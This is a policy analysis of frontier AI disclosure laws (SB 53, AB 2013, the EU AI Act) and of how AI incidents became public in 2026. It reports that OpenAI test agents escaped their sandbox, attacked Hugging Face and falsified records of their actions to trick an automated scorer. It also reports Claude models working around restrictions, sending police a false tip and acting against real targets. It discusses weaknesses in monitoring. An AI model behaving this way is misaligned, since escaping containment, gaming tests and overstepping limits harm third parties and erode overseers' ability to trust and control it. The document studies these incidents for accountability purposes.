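A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That start date would have given the new auditing profession time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. CSIS reports that New York's legislature dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

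### The European regulator's powers

The AI Act applies to more models and more kinds of harm than the state laws. Its full duties begin at a tenth of California's compute threshold, and regulators can also designate smaller models they consider dangerous. Epoch's May 2026 estimates put about fifteen models between the two thresholds. The Act also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which no American frontier law does.

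A voluntary code of practice explains in detail how to meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply. The code requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Some companies thought this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that part of the code, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

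The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model or its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or it can restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue every quarter could be fined up to about $2 billion.

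The EU's rules may still make less safety information public than California's. Signatories of the code send their safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission, and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European system depends on the Commission having enough competent staff, while California's depends on people outside government reading what companies publish. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, while SB 53's rules on internal use do not.

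### Laws on training data

California and the EU have separate rules on training data, a subject SB 53 doesn't mention. The EU requires the provider of any general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The Commission's template requires the provider to name large public datasets and describe its licensed, user and synthetic data. For text from the web, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies can list fewer. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

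The list of domains would help a newspaper check whether a company had copied its website. The template is much less informative about how much data a company used. For text, its middle category runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one company could use 10,000 times as much data as another and tick the same box.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. It covers systems that Californians can use and that a developer has released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with no compute or revenue threshold. The summary must address twelve points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data.

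OpenAI and Anthropic responded with short statements that describe their data by broad category, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic data. An author couldn't tell from them whether either company had used a particular book. That may well be legal, because the statute doesn't specify how much detail a high-level summary needs. The statute also sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

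xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. The company argued that its choice of datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them were trade secrets. AB 2013 has no redaction clause like SB 53's. In xAI's view, the state was taking its property without paying for it, which the Constitution forbids. xAI also argued that the law violated free speech by forcing it to make statements it didn't want to make, and that the wording was too vague to follow.

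The trade-secret argument has some support in earlier cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that a company usually can't claim a taking of its property if it gave the government data knowing the government might disclose it. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies reveal the ingredients of each brand, because the state could have published the companies' recipes.

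The strength of the free-speech argument depends on what the law makes a company say. Courts are more willing to let governments require businesses to state facts than opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Elon Musk's social network, X, against a California law that made platforms explain how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 might be more exposed to this argument than AB 2013, because a company's judgement about whether its model could cause a catastrophe is less plainly factual than the source of a dataset.

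In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AB 2013 while xAI's challenge continued. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described its own too generally to show it was likely to win. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional. The vague statements that companies have posted are easy for California to defend as harmless, but xAI's argument would become stronger if the state demanded enough detail to be useful to copyright owners.

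### Evidence for later rules, or a substitute for them?

Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend it as a first step. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act early but may see serious harm first if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The study recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

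The American Enterprise Institute is a think tank generally wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, takes a similar view. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The strength of this argument depends on the evidence the laws produce. Lawmakers can learn from a summary that a company tested for biological risk and was satisfied with the result, but they would need the method and the scores to set a standard. California also needs people who can judge the disclosures it receives, and they are scarce. Since working on the Carnegie study, one author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

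Critics think SB 53 substitutes disclosure for safety. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* objects that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". It grades the law on ten principles and finds three partly met, five only vaguely met, and two, including the handling of training data, not met at all. Some of these grades are harsh, since they measure the law against goals its sponsors didn't have. But the main complaint is fair, because SB 53 doesn't stop a company from releasing a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, unless the company's framework prohibits the release.

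The history of these laws also supports the critics. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down. CSIS finds that the heavier state proposals failed, while those that passed resemble existing industry practice. This is the danger Ben-Shahar and Schneider described, that a mandate takes the place of a better response. Mandates may also discourage some testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts.

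### California's November 2026 proposals

California's government now wants to go beyond disclosure. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the main ones. The state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training and development as well as after release. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

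These proposals answer the objection that a company can comply with SB 53 by following a weak framework of its own. They would also bring back the shutdown requirement, which CSIS had only months earlier described as losing support. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. In *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*, Rubio-Licht (2026) notes that Newsom presented the plan as an example for the country.

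The recommendations aren't law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide what happens to them. California has already passed two laws that could supply the testers a mandatory system would need. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

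### Duplication and federal pre-emption

Companies also object to having to comply with several states' laws at once. The economist Patrick McLaughlin calls this the "50-state tollbooth problem" in the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), comparing it to the tolls that once slowed shipping on the Rhine. Levi and colleagues also warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws.

So far, the duplication looks modest. A company can post one framework and one system card for all three states, and can meet every incident deadline by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must still report to several offices and, from 2028, pay for the Illinois audit, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can afford that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws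 have effectively created a national standard, since developers will sell the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. The tollbooth comparison would fit better if other states set conflicting rules, or if each wrote its own safety standards, as California now proposes to do.

Having several regulators read the same filings could be an advantage if they could compare their assessments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. A small state could then benefit from a larger state's expertise.

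The federal government could replace all of these laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the three state laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

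The administration has shown more interest in safety since Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, but it has relied on voluntary measures. CSIS describes a June order under which companies can choose to give the government access to models before release. A federal agency also has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The public has no right to see the results of either arrangement.

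CSIS suggests that Congress use the state laws as a blueprint, which would remove the duplication and keep the disclosure. SB 53 partly allows for this, since California may accept an equally strict federal incident-reporting system in place of its own. But a federal law could also override the states without requiring companies to publish anything. One proposed national law, the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

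## What outsiders could check in 2026

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. A California official later said the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. The most detailed account comes from three researchers the company invited to investigate.

### How the break-in became public

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but some got online and attacked Hugging Face. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August hearing.

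KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face noticed and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's disclosure was voluntary, but the company had little choice, since Hugging Face had already published what it knew and might have traced the agents itself. OpenAI was less forthcoming about earlier events. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident that month, in which agents hijacked a German website.

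### Why SB 53 did not apply

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was hurt, so the attack could have been reportable only as a case of a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the attack might not meet that definition (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, and the link to a future catastrophe was weak. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the law is circular, because a company has to report an incident only if the incident meets certain conditions, but officials often can't tell whether it does until they have a report.

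The outside investigation provided an example, published 16 days after Snow gave the state's view. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, so whether they were subverting OpenAI's monitoring is debatable, but the finding is clearly relevant.

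KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test measured hacking.

The public wouldn't have learned much from a report under SB 53 anyway. Companies have 15 days to file, and OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly 12 days after the first hacking actions. The state would have received little more than a date and a short summary, which it could have kept confidential. A reporting duty would have been more useful for the incident involving the German website, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed, but according to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that incident either.

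In late August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not an agent that lies to a stranger or damages a public website.

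In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the cost of such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the rules may be needed. SB 53's main duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which weakens his objection.

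### What the investigators were allowed to examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to help with the analysis. The company gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more.

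They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They also corrected the usual explanation, which OpenAI had given in July, that the agents were looking for the test's answers. In the transcripts, the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. That motive is more worrying for anyone who relies on automated tests, and outsiders couldn't have learned of it from OpenAI's first statement.

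But OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response. The investigators therefore couldn't establish whether managers had ignored warnings. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Mission Local that the report did a good job but hardly touched on OpenAI's organisational failures.

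OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts in the public one. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. OpenAI's ability to refuse future investigations therefore gave it some influence over this one.

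According to The Decoder, METR wants later investigations to go further and try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, then judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. That could take weeks or months. Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for key records with little success. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave a Senate subcommittee an account of the attack in September (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), but METR's staff had seen the evidence on OpenAI's terms.

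### Incidents that only the developer could see

Hugging Face could alert others to the attack because its staff noticed it. When nobody notices an attack, the public depends on the developer to search its own records.

Anthropic began such a search after OpenAI's disclosure. It scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and announced on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

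These are evidently the four escapes in Anthropic's October prospectus, so Almazora was wrong to call them previously undisclosed. Anthropic had already disclosed them voluntarily, and the prospectus made the company legally liable for its account of them.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a broader set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

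In July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026) cover the incident. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

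| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | months later | Reuters |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 16 and 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Claude model's fourth escape from a test | January | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts against real targets in a British government test | July | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
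| Claude model sends police a false tip | July | October | Anthropic |

SB 53 didn't require any of these announcements, because even a reportable incident goes only to the authorities. The British case became public quickly because the institute had run the test itself and held the records. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

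Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the July and August incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two tendencies that the company's system cards had already described. A careful reader of those cards could have known about both tendencies, but not that the models were already acting on them outside the company.

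The number of incidents a developer discloses is a poor measure of its safety, because the count also depends on how hard the developer looked and how much it was willing to publish. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had disclosed no similar escapes, which doesn't show that they had none.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It divides the argument into numbered claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misbehaviour. The public version is redacted but candid in places, and it gives more detail than any American law required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists sections on mistakenly training a model directly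 on misaligned behaviour and on unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources.

METR used Anthropic's internal version of the report to review the section on misalignment, the risk that models act against their developer's wishes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk in July was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

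A reader of the public report could therefore have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason determines how long the conclusion will hold. If monitoring keeps the risk low, it may also work on the next model, whereas the argument that models can't do enough damage gets weaker as they become more capable.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission made the company's safeguards look better than they were. An evaluator who has seen the full and redacted versions can tell readers whether the missing material supports or undermines the company's conclusion, which they can't learn from the description of redactions that SB 53 requires.

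The October reviewers had worked only from a document that Anthropic wrote. In November METR published two further assessments based on much more internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

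The public saw little of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. In October, by contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. METR's wider access made its judgement better informed but harder for anyone else to check.

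Reviews can also improve the documents they examine. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's previous risk report because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Evaluators and financial auditors

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But both companies were still privately seeking strict control until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

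The companies worried most that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to notice that one company's safeguards are worse than another's. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the facts a company most wants to protect can be the ones an evaluator needs to explain a risk.

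On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they also received company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Other evaluators get less. Anthropic told Reuters that it reviews and signs off on reports by new firms while they learn how its models work.

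OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators are more like the auditors of listed companies than the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei has compared them. Like auditors, they belong to private organisations that see confidential records, while bank supervisors work for a government that can punish the bank.

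| | Auditor of a listed US company | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company lets it in | the law requires audited accounts | the company chooses to |
| What it checks against | detailed accounting standards | no settled standard |
| Company's control over the report | cannot edit the auditor's opinion | can redact confidential facts |
| If the company ends the arrangement | must promptly tell investors and report recent disagreements | no comparable legal duty |
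| Who checks the evaluator | a public oversight board and the courts | mostly readers |

Auditors publish little of their evidence, but investors accept their short opinions because auditors follow known standards, must be independent and can be sued. AI evaluators ask for similar trust without most of these safeguards, so redactions reduce the credibility of their reports more than confidentiality reduces that of an audit.

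In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing AI safety, because companies don't make standardised, verifiable claims and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. For example, a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra thinks outsiders need to see the evidence and debate it until researchers agree on methods.

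*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

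The objection about authority is hard to answer, since METR can't compel Anthropic to produce a document or delay a model. The objection about independence is only partly convincing. METR published its view that Anthropic's report was far from adequate, and unlike company auditors, it doesn't take payment for its assessments. But Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Faculty, an Accenture-owned firm that it named in September as its first embedded evaluator, according to The Next Web.

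METR has gained some independence over time. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that participating companies had no right to approve its publication, though some earlier agreements had given companies that right. But METR also says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

### What readers found in the published documents

Outsiders can sometimes catch a problem without any access. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk. The model had reached that level, but the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

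The Midas Project made its case by comparing OpenAI's promises with its statements about the model, much as medical researchers compare a trial's registered outcomes with its published ones. Because of SB 53, if OpenAI had broken its promises, it might also have broken the law. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

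The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. Seven experts graded them on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers from five of the companies. The table shows each company's overall grade and its grades in two of the six subjects.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
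| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The five American companies published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, which suggests the laws had some effect. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models came close to certain dangers. This fits the worry that companies will make fewer firm promises once the state can fine them for breaking one. However, some cited their competitors, and competition might have led to these changes without any law.

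The frameworks were specific enough for the experts to find some important gaps. At xAI, no procedure connected a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group.

The grades deserve some caution. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on AI, and one indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. Another gives credit for taking part in the institute's survey. The experts also chose their own weights, so a C+ summarizes their opinions more than it measures a company's performance.

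The Index covers evidence up to June 3, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The experts ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests, and one of those tests soon led to the most serious known escape. Readers can infer little about whether tests are secure from how broad they are. The Index did recommend that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company.

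To study what happens once people use the models, Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, reports and web pages. It found that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The leading companies made only moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the others made limited progress.

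Child sexual abuse material is an exception. Providers do report cases in which users upload or generate it, probably in large part because American law requires online services to report such material when they learn of it. Partnership on AI says the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown.

### What the laws produced

Most of what outsiders learned about dangerous behaviour in 2026 didn't come from AI disclosure laws.

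| How the information came out | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI disclosure law required it | safety frameworks, summaries of catastrophic-risk tests |
| Another law compelled it | risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, OpenAI's answers to California's subpoenas |
| The developer volunteered it | Anthropic's reports on its incidents, its detailed risk report, access for METR |
| Someone else revealed it | Hugging Face's announcement, the UK institute's report, Reuters on the German website |
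| Someone leaked it | the negotiations over evaluators' publication rights, Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill |

The categories overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks before any law required them, and the prospectus described incidents that Anthropic had already disclosed. The leaked bill discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) would have overridden many state AI laws.

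Outsiders cannot judge the confidential part of SB 53. In their summaries of risk from internal use, the companies might have mentioned the agents' behaviour before July, or they might have included nothing useful.

### The European Commission's planned investigations

The European Commission could get answers that American outsiders haven't gotten. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

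In a formal investigation, the Commission could demand the records that OpenAI excluded from the scope of METR's work, including those on what the company knew before July. It could publish its conclusions without OpenAI's permission, though it would have to protect trade secrets. But some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts these tests as research done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, Europe's stronger law has much the same gap as California's, since the worst incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

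The Commission's choice of targets also gives developers a reason not to look for incidents or disclose them. Anthropic and OpenAI came under suspicion after they disclosed incidents themselves, while a developer that never searched its transcripts has given the Commission nothing to investigate. The Commission could weaken this incentive by demanding test records from developers that have disclosed nothing, and by reducing fines for those that disclose promptly.
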